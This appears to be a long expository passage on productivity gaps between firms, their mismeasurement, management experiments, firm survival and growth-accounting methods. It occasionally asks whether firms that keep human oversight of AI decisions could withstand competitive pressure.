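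The Bureau mostly bases the missing figure on an industry average. If materials typically cost half as much as sales, the Bureau enters $5 million for a plant that reported sales of $10 million and left materials blank. This makes plants that left blanks look typical. In the median industry in 2002, the ratio of materials to sales varied only a fifth as much among the figures the Bureau filled in as among those the plants reported.

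White and colleagues replaced the Bureau's figures using regression trees. This method sorts plants into small groups with similar values for several reported characteristics, then fills each blank with the answer of a plant drawn at random from the same group. Because any one draw is arbitrary, they repeated the process 100 times and averaged the results. The TFP gap between the 75th and 25th percentiles was on average 16 log points wider than with the Bureau's figures in 2002, and 12 log points wider in 2007.

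So blank answers make the gaps look smaller than they are. But the answers plants give also contain mistakes, and the Bureau edits those too. Rotemberg and White (2021), in *Plant-to-Table(s and Figures)*, compared the edited data with the original reports and found much more variation in the originals. They scored how well industries divide inputs among plants, using a score that falls as gaps in revenue productivity widen. Even without the most extreme plants, the score was about five times as high in the edited data as in the originals for 2002 and 2007, and 50 times as high for 2012.

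A fifty-fold difference probably comes largely from mistakes, such as entering dollars where the form asks for thousands, so the original reports are a poor guide to the true gaps. White and colleagues also took their random draws from reported answers, so some of the variation they restored may be reporting error.

### Wrong answers

In *Misallocation or Mismeasurement?*, Bils, Klenow and Ruane (2020) estimate the effect of wrong answers without auditing the plants' books. Suppose Plants C and D both report inputs of 100 and sales of 150. C's figures are correct, but D sells only 100 and overstates its sales by the same 50 every year.

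Both plants then become more efficient, cut their prices and expand, using 10% more inputs. In the model behind the test, their true sales also rise by 10%. C's reported sales rise by 10%, from 150 to 165. D's true sales rise from 100 to 110, so its reported sales rise from 150 to 160, or only 6.7%. The error can be detected from this smaller rise. Dividing 6.7% by the 10% rise in inputs gives 0.67, and multiplying D's reported ratio of sales to inputs, 1.5, by 0.67 gives the true ratio of 1.

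Bils and colleagues sorted plants into ten groups by revenue productivity and measured how sales growth varied with input growth in each group. They had 1.4 million year-to-year changes at American plants between 1978 and 2013, and 318,000 at Indian plants between 1985 and 2013. In the least productive tenth of American plants, 10% faster input growth came with 10.5% faster sales growth, compared with only 5.4% in the most productive tenth. The Indian figures were 10.9% and 8.8%, so measurement errors seem to be a smaller problem there.

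From these responses, they estimate that true differences make up 27% to 43% of the variance of revenue productivity in the United States, depending on the period, and 70% to 76% in India. A percentile gap shrinks by less than the variance because it is proportional to the standard deviation, the square root of the variance. The American estimate for 1978 to 1984 is 40%, which would cut the 90-10 gap in Syverson's 1977 figures from 65 log points to about 41, or from a ratio of 1.9 to 1.5.

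Errors also seem to explain most of the recent widening of the gaps. The measured variance more than doubled between 1978–1984 and 2006–2013, but the corrected variance rose by only about half. Bils and colleagues do not know why American data got so much worse.

Their method may overstate how much of the gap is real. It cannot detect errors that grow in proportion to the plant's size, such as consistently overstating sales by 20%. It also works badly when errors are very large. In data simulated to resemble American plants from 1978 to 1984, it attributed 33% of the variance to true differences, when the correct share was 14%. For 2006 to 2013, it attributed 24%, when the correct share was under 2%.

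However, the method can mistake a fixed cost for an error. If a plant's safety department stays the same size however much the plant produces, the plant's total inputs grow more slowly than its sales when it expands, just as they would if its records overstated inputs by a constant amount. Bils and colleagues acknowledge that their correction covers overhead as well as mistakes. But overhead is a real cost, and it could include a department that reviews the decisions of AI systems.

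### Better workers and unrecorded assets

Part of a firm's measured productivity lead may come from unusually able staff. This kind of lead need not bring extra profit, because any firm can get better workers by paying more. The source of the lead also affects how an industry improves. Able workers can move to whichever firm pays them most, while a good business strategy may spread only if the firm that has it grows or others copy it.

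Fox and Smeets (2011), in *Does Input Quality Drive Measured Differences in Firm Productivity?*, tested whether differences in worker quality explain the gaps. They matched records on every Danish resident to the accounts of firms in eight industries, including furniture, hotels and computer services. The data included each worker's schooling, experience, wage, and years with the firm and in the industry. Before adjusting for these, they found an average 90-10 ratio for TFP, based on value added, of 3.27. After the fullest adjustment it was 2.68, so the gap fell from 118 log points to 99. The adjustment removed about twice as much in services and publishing as in manufacturing.

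Even this correction may be too large. If efficient firms attract better workers, or share their profits through higher wages, the adjustment attributes some of the firm's own efficiency to its staff. It could also miss abilities that neither schooling nor wages reflect. But these data are far more detailed than most researchers have, and most of the gap remained after the adjustment.

For comparison, Fox and Smeets checked whether a firm's employment growth over the previous five years could account for its productivity. In food, furniture and publishing, growth explained almost none of the variation in productivity, so the more productive firms had not been expanding noticeably faster than the rest.

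The role of intangible capital, such as software, designs, reputation and well-rehearsed procedures, is harder to test. Accounts usually treat spending on these assets as a running cost, so the assets do not appear in K, and a firm can look efficient because it is drawing on years of unrecorded investment. No correction comparable to the Danish one shows how much of the gap this explains. But researchers can introduce one intangible asset, better management, in randomly chosen plants and measure the effect on output.

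### From management surveys to an experiment

Bloom and Van Reenen use telephone surveys to score companies from 1 to 5 on how they monitor production, set targets and reward staff. American manufacturers average 3.33 and Indian ones 2.69, and many Indian firms score very low. Companies with higher scores tend to be more productive and profitable, grow faster and survive longer. The Census Bureau has since surveyed a large sample of American factories about similar practices. Only 18% used at least three-quarters of a basic package of these practices.

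These correlations do not prove that good management causes better performance. PEDL (2017), a research programme on private firms in low-income countries, points out that more profitable firms may attract better managers. Following the same firms over time does not fully solve the problem, because something else may change both their management and their performance.

In *Does Management Matter?*, Bloom, Eifert and colleagues (2011) ran an experiment among firms that weave cotton cloth near Mumbai. They offered free consulting to 66 firms with 100 to 1,000 employees, and 17 accepted. These firms averaged about 270 employees and $7.5 million in annual sales, large by Indian standards. They were similar in size and management scores to the firms that did not take part, but may have been more willing to accept advice.

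Many of the factories were dirty and disorganised, and stored yarn and spare parts without any formal system, according to J-PAL's *Increasing Firm Productivity through Management Consulting Services in India*. Oil stains, broken threads and wrong colours were so common that checking and mending cloth took up 19% of the workforce.

A large international consultancy spent a month diagnosing problems in every plant in the experiment. In a randomly chosen group of plants, the consultants then spent four more months helping managers introduce 38 standard practices, such as maintaining machines regularly, recording why they broke down and keeping the factory floor tidy. The control plants got only the diagnosis, so the comparison probably understates the effect of the whole programme.

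The first version of *Does Management Matter?* put the productivity gain at 11%. The published version raised this to 17% in the first year, from better quality, greater efficiency and smaller inventories. Within three years, the treated firms had also opened more plants.

The data cover only 28 plants, so chance is a serious concern. Bloom and colleagues had about 100 weeks of records from each plant, and they used permutation tests, which reshuffle the treatment and control labels to see how often chance alone produces a difference that large. The trial is good evidence that management affected productivity in these factories, but it cannot establish the average effect in other industries.

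A 17% gain is about 16 log points, a tenth of the five-to-one gap between the most and least productive manufacturers in India. But the consultants changed a limited set of practices in a few months and did not replace the managers, so the full effect of good management could be larger.

### Which practices lasted

*Do Management Interventions Last?*, a follow-up study, examined the firms nine years after the experiment. The original treatment plants had dropped about half of the practices they had adopted, but were still far ahead of the control plants. Firms most often blamed the dropped practices on managers leaving and directors having too little time.

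The practices that lasted were mostly those tied to quality and inventory. The World Bank's account of the follow-up lists several that at least ten plants had adopted and none had dropped, including systematic records of defects, preventive maintenance and a system for disposing of old stock. Plants were more likely to abandon practices that needed managers' daily attention, such as updating wall displays. Managers may therefore have kept the profitable practices and dropped those that weren't worth their time. If so, losing half the practices would have meant losing less than half the benefit.

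The World Bank also reports a long-run gain of 35% in labour productivity, as treated firms ran more looms per employee over time. Some of this gain may come from buying looms, so it is not comparable with the 17% gain in the first year.

### Why profitable practices did not spread

PEDL puts the price of the consulting at about $250,000 per firm and the first-year increase in profit at $325,000. A firm paying full price would therefore have recovered its money in about nine months. Yet these firms had typically been in business for 20 years without adopting the practices, and most of those offered the consulting free turned it down. Some said they did not need help with management, and others objected that it would take a day a week of senior managers' time.

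Bloom and colleagues think ignorance was a major reason firms had not adopted the practices. Many owners had never heard of some of them, or did not see how they could help. Several saw no need for quality control because their cloth was as good as that of other local firms, but those firms had the same problem.

Competition did little to correct these problems. The International Growth Centre (2011), which funded the project, attributes this to tariffs of 50% on Chinese cloth and limits on foreign ownership. Owners were also reluctant to give authority to anyone outside the family, which made it hard for a well-run firm to expand and take customers from the others. During the trial, better records let owners monitor their plant managers more closely, and the owners let them make more of the decisions about hiring, pay and investment.

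The follow-up also found that, even after nine years, many practices had spread between plants of the same firm but few had spread from one firm to another. In this industry at least, a firm could lose about a seventh of its potential output (17/117) for decades without going out of business or learning to do better.

That is a long time to survive, but a firm keeping humans in control of AI could not count on the same protection. Its owners would probably know about the alternative, because companies that sell AI systems have a strong incentive to advertise the savings. Tariffs would also do little to protect it from domestic rivals.

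### The gap that remains

The corrections cannot be added together. Bils and colleagues, for example, measure labour by what it costs, so their figures already allow for much of the difference in worker quality. A reasonable working figure for the true 90-10 gap in revenue productivity in American manufacturing in the late 1970s is 41 log points. If the method errs as badly as it does in the simulations, the figure would be nearer 25. Filling in the blank answers properly would raise it again, but nobody has measured by how much for that period.

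Errors are unlikely to fully explain the gaps, because purely random mistakes would not predict which plants close. White and colleagues used their own method of filling in missing data to repeat Foster and colleagues' analysis linking low productivity to closure. The link remained but was about a third weaker for revenue productivity. Some of that weakening may come from noise added by the method's random draws.

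If the true productivity gap is narrower than the measured one, losing a given share of output to oversight pushes a plant that cannot raise its prices further down the ranking. A median plant that loses 10% of its output falls to the 34th percentile under the measured gap, the 26th if the true gap is 41 log points, and the 14th if it is 25. With a 20% loss, it falls to the 19th, 8th and 1st percentiles respectively. The drop would be smaller if plants were ranked by physical productivity, which varies more widely.

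Measurement errors also make market selection look weaker than it is. Customers and owners respond only to real differences in productivity, so the estimated response per log point of measured productivity is too small. If real differences make up 40% of the variance in measured productivity and the errors are random, a simple regression finds about 40% of the true effect. If that regression shows that plants measured as 10 log points less productive grow 1 percentage point a year more slowly, plants that really are 10 log points less productive grow about 2.5 points a year more slowly.

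## Survival studies of which firms close, and how quickly

Closure is the easiest part of market selection to observe, because a business that shuts drops out of official records. About half of new American establishments (single places of business, such as shops or plants) close within five years. Of those that opened in March 2019, 51.6% were still operating in March 2024 (Rim 2025, *Half of new US companies disappear within 5 years*).

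Businesses are most likely to close when they are new. The Bureau of Labor Statistics found that 20.4% of the establishments that opened in March 2013 closed within a year, and 34.7% were still open after ten. In Rim's figures for businesses founded since 1994, about one in five reaches its twentieth year and 13% reach their thirtieth. Combining these figures gives only approximate closure rates by age because they come from different groups of businesses.

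| Age | Share still open at the end of the period | Share of the remaining businesses that close each year |
|---|---|---|
| First year | 80% | 20% |
| Years 2 to 5 | 52% | 10% |
| Years 6 to 10 | 35% | 8% |
| Years 11 to 20 | 20% | 5% |
| Years 21 to 30 | 13% | 4% |

European businesses follow a similar pattern. Of the Croatian enterprises born in 2019, 18% closed in their first year, while about 9% of those still open after four years closed in their fifth, according to the Croatian Bureau of Statistics. After five years, 49% were still open. In Belgium, Statbel's *Survivals of VAT-registered enterprises* gives five-year survival rates of 63% to 66%, depending on the region. Across the European Union in 2023, closures equalled 8.5% of all enterprises and openings 10.5%, according to official data reported by Euronews (2025).

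Definitions explain some of the differences between countries. Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, does not count an enterprise as dead if it merged, split up or restructured. American figures count an establishment as closed even if its parent company still operates elsewhere. None of these rates separates bankruptcies from owners' retirements, so the 4% of old American establishments that close each year include many that were doing well enough.

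### Up or out

Small businesses close more often than large ones. In Bulgaria, 80.0% of the enterprises born in 2023 survived into 2024, compared with 93.1% of those with ten or more employees, according to the National Statistical Institute's *Business Demography*. Poleg finds in *Factory Closures Are Concentrated Among Small and Young Establishments* that the smallest American manufacturing establishments account for 77.1% of closures. That share excludes establishments with 100 or more employees, whose figures the government withholds.

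Most new businesses are small, so researchers can easily mistake an effect of age for an effect of size. In *Who Creates Jobs?*, Haltiwanger, Jarmin and Miranda (2013) used census records to separate the two and found no systematic relationship between size and growth among firms of the same age. Young firms account for most of the fast growth that politicians often credit to small businesses.

Young firms also fail more often, so they tend either to expand or to disappear, a pattern economists call "up or out". It fits Jovanovic's theory, in which owners start out unsure how good their firms are and soon learn. For example, of the American establishments that opened in March 1994, 18% were left by March 2017, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *18 percent of businesses opening in March 1994 remained open* (2018). Average employment per surviving establishment had risen from 9.1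 workers in 1995 to 22.7. Some of that rise came from small establishments closing and dropping out of the average, but the survivors must also have hired a good deal.

Counting closures therefore exaggerates the share of the economy that exit removes. In 2009, 26% of the establishments were still open, and they employed 62% as many people as the whole group had at the start (Bureau of Labor Statistics, 2010). By 2017, only 18% were still open, but they employed 56% as many. Over those eight years, the group lost nearly a third of its remaining establishments but only about a tenth of its jobs.

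New firms are even smaller in Europe. Eurostat's *Business demography statistics* (2024) reports that 3.4 million businesses were started in the EU in 2022 and created 3.7 million jobs, or about 1.1 each. Many of these businesses must consist of one person. When one of them closes, the exit rate rises as much as it would if a car factory closed.

In March 2018, establishments at least 25 years old had 43.9% of American private-sector jobs and those less than a year old had 2.5%, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *43.9 percent of private employment in business establishments at least 25 years* (2019). In manufacturing, those less than a year old had 0.7% of jobs. In Oregon, the 15% of private establishments in March 2025 that dated from before March 1993 employed 40% of the state's private-sector workers, according to Grimoldby's *The Age of Oregon's Private Business Establishments*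 (2026).

Job losses come mainly from businesses that stay open. In the first quarter of 2025, closing establishments shed 1.0% of American private-sector jobs and shrinking ones shed 4.4%, according to national figures published by the Puerto Rico Department of Labor. The 1.0% overstates exit because it includes seasonal businesses that later reopen. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Business Employment Dynamics* (2026) reports that establishment deaths, its term for lasting closures, eliminated 939,000 jobs in one recent quarter. Closing and shrinking establishments together shed 7.6 million jobs in the third quarter of 2025 and 7.2 million in the fourth, according to successive Bureau releases. Lasting closures account for roughly an eighth of the jobs that businesses shed.

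Most of this movement has nothing to do with productivity. Shops hire for Christmas and let people go in January, and in the first quarter of 2025 expanding establishments added as many jobs as shrinking ones cut. But the figures indicate where to look for the effect of an oversight cost. The companies whose decisions matter most to society are mostly large and old, and such companies seldom close. If competition weakens them, it will probably take some of their business long before it closes them.

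### Eleven plain products

The official tables record a business's age, size and industry but not how efficient it was. To test whether inefficient plants are more likely to close, researchers need data on each plant's inputs, output and prices, and must check later whether the plant still exists. Foster and colleagues assembled such data for American producers of eleven goods that vary little from one maker to another: cardboard boxes, white bread, carbon black (a sooty powder used in tyres), roasted coffee, ready-mixed concrete, oak flooring, petrol, block ice, processed ice, hardwood plywood and raw cane sugar.

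Physical output is easier to compare across plants when the product is uniform. A thousand cubic yards of concrete is much the same whichever plant made it, while one factory's cars may be worth twice as much as the same number from another. The census of manufactures collects both the quantity and the dollar value of each plant's shipments, so dividing value by quantity gives the plant's average price for the year. Foster and colleagues could therefore calculate both physical and revenue productivity for the same plants.

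Foster and colleagues' sample has 17,669 observations, each of one plant in one census, from five censuses between 1977 and 1997. They left out the smallest plants, plants that made less than half their revenue from the product being studied, and plants whose implied price was more than ten times the median or less than a tenth of it. Because concrete plants supply 69% of the observations and petrol refineries supply 79% of the revenue, they did each analysis twice, once counting all plants equally and once weighting them by revenue. The findings on closure hardly changed, which suggests that neither concrete nor petrol alone produced them.

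Between one census and the next, five years later, 19.6% of plants closed. The rate ranged from 9.0% for petrol refineries to 27.7% for makers of processed ice. Foster and colleagues say this turnover is consistent with earlier findings by Dunne, Roberts and Samuelson, who studied entry and exit across American manufacturing in the 1980s. However, it is about half the 40% that Hopenhayn gives for manufacturing firms. One reason may be that a firm can disappear while its plant continues under a new owner. The exclusion of the smallest plants is a less likely reason, because Foster and colleagues found similar turnover when they included them.

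A high exit rate can mean that an industry is replacing its plants or that it is shrinking. Concrete lost 22% of its plants every five years, but new plants made up 27% of those in the next census. Cane sugar lost 17%, and new plants made up only 4%. The broader sugar industry shrank from 66 plants in 1977 to 39 in 1997. Some of the sugar plants that closed may have been efficient enough to survive in a growing industry.

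### Why new plants look less efficient than they are

Earlier studies, which mostly used revenue productivity, found that new plants were about as productive as existing ones or slightly less so. This was puzzling because new plants can install the latest equipment. A common explanation was that newcomers take years to learn to run their plants well, which cancels out the benefit of the equipment.

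Foster and colleagues found that low prices explain much of the puzzle. In logarithms, revenue productivity is physical productivity plus price. With plants weighted by revenue, new plants' physical productivity was 4.5 log points higher than that of plants at least 15 years old, but their prices were 4.4 log points lower. Their revenue productivity was therefore only 0.1 log points higher, and a researcher with only sales figures would have concluded that the new plants had no advantage.

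The pattern holds mainly for large new plants. When every plant counts equally, new plants are only 1.3 log points more efficient than old ones and charge practically the same prices. Reporting errors are another possible source of the pattern. If a plant overstates the tonnage it shipped, it will seem more efficient than it was, and its prices will seem lower. Such errors can exaggerate the general tendency of efficient plants to charge less, but they would explain the difference between new and old plants only if new plants overstated their output more.

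Newcomers may charge less because they have few customers and need to attract more, though Foster and colleagues do not settle the question. At the same price, a new plant sold about 43% less than an old one, and plants that had first appeared ten years earlier still sold 27% less. A lack of customers may therefore explain the high closure rate among young businesses as much as poor production does.

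### Efficiency and demand as causes of closure

To compare the two influences, Foster and colleagues measured how much customers wanted each plant's product. They first estimated a demand curve for every product, which gives the quantity a typical plant sells at each price. A plant's demand score is its actual sales minus the sales the curve predicts at its price. They did not remove the effect of local incomes from the score, so a plant can score higher because it is in a rich area.

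The slope of the demand curve is hard to estimate because a plant with eager customers can both charge more and sell more, so a simple comparison of prices and sales makes customers look less sensitive to price than they are. Foster and colleagues therefore used only the price differences that they could predict from physical productivity. Efficient plants tend to charge less because their costs are lower, and those lower costs should be unrelated to how much customers like the plant. For concrete plants, the simple comparison implies that a 1% price increase reduces sales by 0.8%, while the corrected estimate is 5.9%.

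They then used a probit, a regression for yes-or-no outcomes, to estimate how each characteristic changes the chance that a plant closes before the next census. The table gives the effect of being one standard deviation above the average for the same product and year. The last column compares plants that are alike in the characteristic named in brackets.

| Characteristic | One standard deviation | Change in closure rate, on its own | Change in closure rate, other characteristic held fixed |
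|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue productivity | 22 log points | −1.4 points | |
| Physical productivity | 26 log points | −1.0 points | −1.6 (price), −1.2 (demand) |
| Price | 18 log points | −0.4 points | −1.2 (physical productivity) |
| Demand | 116 log points | −5.0 points | −5.0 (physical productivity) |

Price alone has an effect on survival too small to distinguish from chance, because a high price can reflect either weak competition or high costs. A plant may charge $120 a yard for concrete because builders nearby have no alternative, in which case it is likely to survive, or because its costs are so high that it cannot charge less, in which case it is unlikely to. Between two equally efficient plants, however, the one with the higher price earns more on every yard. For the same reason, efficiency looks more important among plants that charge the same price.

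Demand predicts survival much better than efficiency does. Foster and colleagues write that its effect is three to four times as large, but the coefficients and standard deviations in their tables imply a ratio closer to six, with 5.5 points for demand and 0.9 for physical productivity. The average plant that closed had sold about 30% less at the same price than the plants that continued, but it had been only 2 log points less efficient. If efficiency follows a bell curve, that puts it at about the 47th percentile of the survivors.

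These estimates come from the 2005 working paper. Foster and colleagues draw the same conclusions about selection in their 2008 *American Economic Review* article. Earlier research had not separated efficiency from demand, which push prices in opposite directions, and so had understated the effect of each on survival.

An oversight cost raises a firm's estimated risk of closing only slightly. A plant 10 log points less efficient than another that charged the same price was about 0.6 percentage points more likely to close within five years. When the two plants instead had equal demand, so that the less efficient one could pass some of its extra cost on to customers, the difference was about 0.3 percentage points. An owner would find it hard to notice either difference against a normal closure rate of 20%.

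The true penalty is probably larger, partly because errors in the data shrink the estimates. If only 40% of the measured variance in productivity is real, as Bils and colleagues estimate for American manufacturing in the late 1970s and early 1980s, the two figures rise to roughly 1.5 and 0.9 points.

Persistence is a more important reason. Among plants that stayed open, only 31% of a gap in physical productivity typically remained five years later, compared with 62% of a gap in demand. Foster and colleagues suggest that this difference helps explain why demand matters more to survival. A plant that was inefficient in the 1982 census might have recovered by 1984, and its owners might have expected it to. A permanent rule that people must approve every decision gives owners no such reason to wait, so it should raise the risk of closure by more than an ordinary productivity gap of the same size.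 The study does not separate permanent gaps from temporary ones, so it cannot show how much more.

### What the demand score contains

The demand score is a residual, like TFP, and contains whatever makes a plant sell more than the demand curve predicts. That could include loyal customers, a nearby building boom, a lack of local competitors, or differences in quality, which remain even in products as uniform as bagged ice. Foster and colleagues estimate one price sensitivity per product, so a plant whose customers are less sensitive to price than usual may also get a misleading score.

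The score is also closely related to size. A plant with a score one standard deviation above average sells about three times as much as an average plant at the same price. Large plants survive more often for several reasons, which may include cheaper credit or a parent company that can cover a bad year. Foster and colleagues do not control for size because they regard it as a result of efficiency and demand. That is reasonable if a plant is large because customers want its product. But if size itself protects a plant, some of the protection they attribute to demand comes from size.

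Foster and colleagues' measure of efficiency has a similar problem on a smaller scale. They count materials and energy by what each plant spent on them. They did not adjust for differences in the prices plants paid, partly because materials prices were available only for a much smaller sample. A bakery that pays more for the same flour therefore looks less efficient than its neighbour. This matters little for predicting closure, since expensive flour and wasted flour both reduce profit, but it means physical productivity partly reflects bargaining and location.

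Even with these faults, the study is strong evidence that selection acts on profit and only indirectly on efficiency. Its estimates imply that 7 log points of extra demand offset the effect of 10 log points of lost efficiency on a plant's chance of closure. An inefficient concrete plant with enough builders nearby can outlast a better-run plant with fewer. An accounting firm that keeps people in charge of its AI systems could likewise outlast a more efficient rival, if clients value this enough to give it about 7% more work at the same price for every 10% of efficiency it gives up.

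We can't tell from the concrete and sugar industries whether clients would reward human oversight. Oversight changes how a firm makes decisions, and customers can reward it only if they can tell that it is there. In most of the eleven industries, buyers have little reason to care how the plant makes its decisions, and much of the demand for a local product such as concrete depends on distance. Professional services differ more in quality and depend more on trust, so customers have more room to protect a costly practice, but an automated rival also has more room to win those customers by doing better work.

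## Growth accounting for reallocation, entry and exit

Economists split an industry's productivity growth into gains inside surviving plants, shifts of business between those plants, and net entry, which is the effect of new plants replacing old ones. Over a decade, they often find that net entry accounts for about a quarter of the growth, and in some service industries for nearly all of it, even though the plants that closed in the eleven-product study had been only slightly less efficient than the ones that stayed open. There are several ways to make the split, and they can give very different answers.

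### The formulas

Each method begins with the industry's average productivity:

P = Σ s × p

Here p is the logarithm of a plant's productivity, s is its share of the industry's output or jobs, and Σ is the sum over all plants. The average rises from P₁ in the first year to P₂ in the last, and growth accounting divides P₂ − P₁ among the plants.

*Aggregate Productivity Growth* (Foster, Haltiwanger and Krizan, 2001) compares plants with P₁, the industry's average productivity in the first year. The "within" part of growth is the productivity change at surviving plants, weighted by their initial shares. In the "between" part, a surviving plant that gains share adds to growth if its initial productivity was above P₁. The "cross" part is positive when the plants that improve are the ones that gain share. New plants add to growth if their productivity is above P₁, and closures add to growth if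 the closed plants' productivity was below it.

Griliches and Regev, in a 1995 study of Israeli industry, used averages of the first and last years instead, written s̄, p̄ and P̄ in the table below. This spreads the cross part over the within and between parts and makes the results less sensitive to measurement errors. If a plant overstates its output in the last year, both its productivity and its share of output seem to have risen, so a separate cross part comes out too large.

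Olley and Pakes, who studied makers of telecommunications equipment, did not need to follow individual plants. They split the industry's average in a single year:

P = m + Σ (s − 1/n) × (p − m)

Here n is the number of plants and m is their simple average productivity, which counts large and small plants equally. The second term, the covariance, is positive when the more productive plants have larger shares. Comparing the covariance between two years shows whether business has become more concentrated in productive plants, but not how much of the change came from entry and exit.

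Melitz and Polanec (2015), in *Dynamic Olley-Pakes productivity decomposition with entry and exit*, extend Olley and Pakes's split to account for plants that open or close. They apply the split to the surviving plants alone, then compare new plants with the survivors in the last year of the period and closing plants with the survivors in the first year.

| Part of growth | Foster, Haltiwanger and Krizan | Griliches and Regev | Melitz and Polanec |
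|---|---|---|---|
| Within survivors | Σ s₁(p₂ − p₁) | Σ s̄(p₂ − p₁) | change in survivors' m |
| Between survivors | Σ (s₂ − s₁)(p₁ − P₁) | Σ (s₂ − s₁)(p̄ − P̄) | change in survivors' covariance |
| Cross | Σ (s₂ − s₁)(p₂ − p₁) | none | none |
| Entry (summed over new plants) | Σ s₂(p₂ − P₁) | Σ s₂(p₂ − P̄) | Σ s₂(p₂ − survivors' average in last year) |
| Exit (summed over closed plants) | Σ s₁(P₁ − p₁) | Σ s₁(P̄ − p₁) | Σ s₁(survivors' average in first year − p₁) |

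### One small industry, split three ways

Suppose an industry starts with three firms. Over ten years, one improves, one shrinks, and one closes and a new firm replaces it. Productivity is in log points relative to the industry's average in year 0, and all the numbers are invented.

| | Share, year 0 | Share, year 10 | Productivity, year 0 | Productivity, year 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Improving firm | 40% | 60% | 10 | 30 |
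| Shrinking firm | 40% | 20% | 0 | 0 |
| Closing firm | 20% | | −20 | |
| Newcomer | | 20% | | 15 |
| Industry average | | | 0 | 21 |

In Foster, Haltiwanger and Krizan's method, the within part is 0.4 × 20 = 8 points, because the improving firm started with 40% of the market and became 20 points more productive. Its extra 20% of the market gives a between part of 0.2 × 10 = 2 and a cross part of 0.2 × 20 = 4. The newcomer adds 0.2 × 15 = 3, and the closure adds 0.2 × 20 = 4. The other two methods divide the same 21 points differently.

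| Part of growth | Foster, Haltiwanger and Krizan | Griliches and Regev | Melitz and Polanec |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within survivors | 8 | 10 | 10 |
| Between survivors | 2 | 4 | 7.5 |
| Cross | 4 | | |
| Entry | 3 | 0.9 | −1.5 |
| Exit | 4 | 6.1 | 5 |
| Net entry (entry plus exit) | 7 | 7 | 3.5 |

Net entry accounts for a third of growth in the first two methods and a sixth in the last. The newcomer's contribution changes sign between methods because it is far more productive than the industry was in year 0 but less productive than the two survivors were on average in year 10. Including it lowers the year-10 average from 22.5 to 21.

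Both figures for net entry are correct, but they depend on different assumptions about how the closing firm would have done had it stayed open. If it had kept its 20% of the market and its productivity of −20, the industry's average in year 10 would have been 14, so replacing it was worth 7 points. If it had kept that share but improved by 17.5 points, as the survivors' average did, its productivity would have reached −2.5, so replacing it was worth only 3.5 points. A firm that refuses a new technology is probably closer to the first case, since it would not have kept up with the rest of the industry.

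The length of the period matters too. Suppose the newcomer had replaced the closing firm by year 5, when the newcomer's productivity was still −5. A single ten-year step counts all of its later improvement as entry. Two five-year steps count its rise from −5 to 15 as a gain within a surviving firm, because it is already part of the industry by year 5. Net entry's total therefore falls from 7 points to 3, even though both calculations use Foster, Haltiwanger and Krizan's formula.

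### American manufacturing

Before 2001, published estimates of the share of TFP growth that came from within surviving plants ranged from 23% to 100%. To find out why, Foster, Haltiwanger and Krizan applied several methods to the same census records of American factories. They split growth within each four-digit industry and averaged the results across industries.

TFP grew by 10.2 log points between 1977 and 1987. With their own method, 48% of this came from gains within surviving plants, −8% from shifts between them, 34% from the cross part and 26% from net entry. With Griliches and Regev's method, the within part was 65%, the between part 10% and net entry 25%. As in the example, the two figures for net entry are close because the new plants' share of output, 21%, was almost the same as the 22% that closing plants had held.

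Melitz and Polanec's method would give a much lower figure. New plants in 1987 were about 9% more productive than the survivors had been in 1977, but about 1% less productive than the survivors were in 1987. The plants that closed had been about 4% less productive than the survivors in 1977. With these rounded averages, the formula gives a net entry contribution of about 0.7 points, or 7% of growth.

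Foster, Haltiwanger and Krizan attribute 26% of productivity growth to net entry, but they recognise that some of this contribution would appear even if plants opened and closed at random. Net entry's share of growth would then simply reflect new and closing plants' share of output. They call the actual contribution disproportionate because it exceeds that output share, though the difference is only a few percentage points.

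The ten-year span also raises their estimate of net entry's contribution. When they used five-year periods, net entry accounted for 25% of growth in 1977–82 and 14% in 1982–87. Those percentages come to about 1.7 log points, compared with 2.7 when they measured the decade in one step. Part of the difference arises because young plants improve. Among plants that opened between 1972 and 1977 and were still open in 1987, average TFP rose from 1.7 log points below that of established plants to 1.8 above.

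Net entry's contribution barely changed between the boom of 1982–87 and 1987–92, rising from about 1.0 to 1.2 log points. Its share of total growth rose to 35% mainly because total growth fell from 7.3 log points to 3.3.

Results for labour productivity depend on the weights. The cross part is 37% of growth in output per hour when plants are weighted by their share of output, but −14% when they are weighted by their share of hours worked. It turns negative because plants that replace workers with machines raise their output per hour while their share of hours falls. If firms automate with AI, an account weighted by employment could therefore make it look as if business were moving away from the firms that improve most, even if those firms were gaining customers.

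Olley and Pakes's split, applied to the same factories, compares the industry's average productivity with what it would have been if every plant had the same share of output. The actual average was only about 5 log points higher in 1977 and 6 log points higher in 1987. More productive plants had more of the output, but not much more, considering that the 90th-percentile plant was about 65 log points more productive than the 10th.

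### Where surviving firms improve quickly

The methods' results differ most when surviving firms are improving fast. Melitz and Polanec compared the methods using data on Slovenian manufacturing firms from 1995 to 2000, after the country had freed prices, privatised state companies and made it easier to start a firm. Value added per worker rose by 50.3 log points over that period.

| Part of growth, in log points | Foster, Haltiwanger and Krizan's method | Griliches and Regev's method | Melitz and Polanec's method |
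|---|---|---|---|
| Surviving firms | 34.5 | 34.7 | 44.9 |
| Entry | 9.9 | 4.1 | −2.3 |
| Exit | 6.0 | 11.6 | 7.7 |

New firms were less productive than the survivors every year, so their contribution is negative in the last column. From 1995 to 1996, all three methods gave similar figures for entry, between −2.2 and −2.9 points. The figures diverged only over longer periods, as the survivors' growth accumulated.

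With the new method, Melitz and Polanec also estimate that the shift of business toward better surviving firms added 12 points, more than twice the figure from either older method. So a lower figure for net entry does not mean that reallocation as a whole mattered less. In a fast-growing economy, competition may work more by moving customers between surviving firms than by closing weak ones.

### Shops and garages

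Entry and exit account for much more of the growth in some services. Foster, Haltiwanger and Krizan studied American car repair shops between 1987 and 1992, when cars were becoming more electronic and garages needed costlier diagnostic equipment. Output per worker grew by 2.4%. Net entry contributed 2.7 percentage points, and the surviving shops' contribution was slightly negative.

The shops that closed had been about 16% less productive than the survivors. New shops were still about 7% less productive than the survivors, so the gain came from weak shops closing rather than from highly productive ones opening. The choice of method matters little here because the surviving shops' average productivity hardly changed. Foster, Haltiwanger and Krizan call these results exploratory, since few researchers had used the data before. The results also cover only five years, and productivity in the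 industry rose and fell sharply with the business cycle.

In *Market Selection, Reallocation, and Restructuring in the U.S. Retail Trade Sector*, the same three economists later found that virtually all labour productivity growth across American retail in the 1990s came from more productive new stores displacing much less productive ones that closed.

The data follow stores rather than companies, so an old chain that replaces a weak branch with a better one adds to both entry and exit. New companies therefore did not necessarily produce nearly all the growth.

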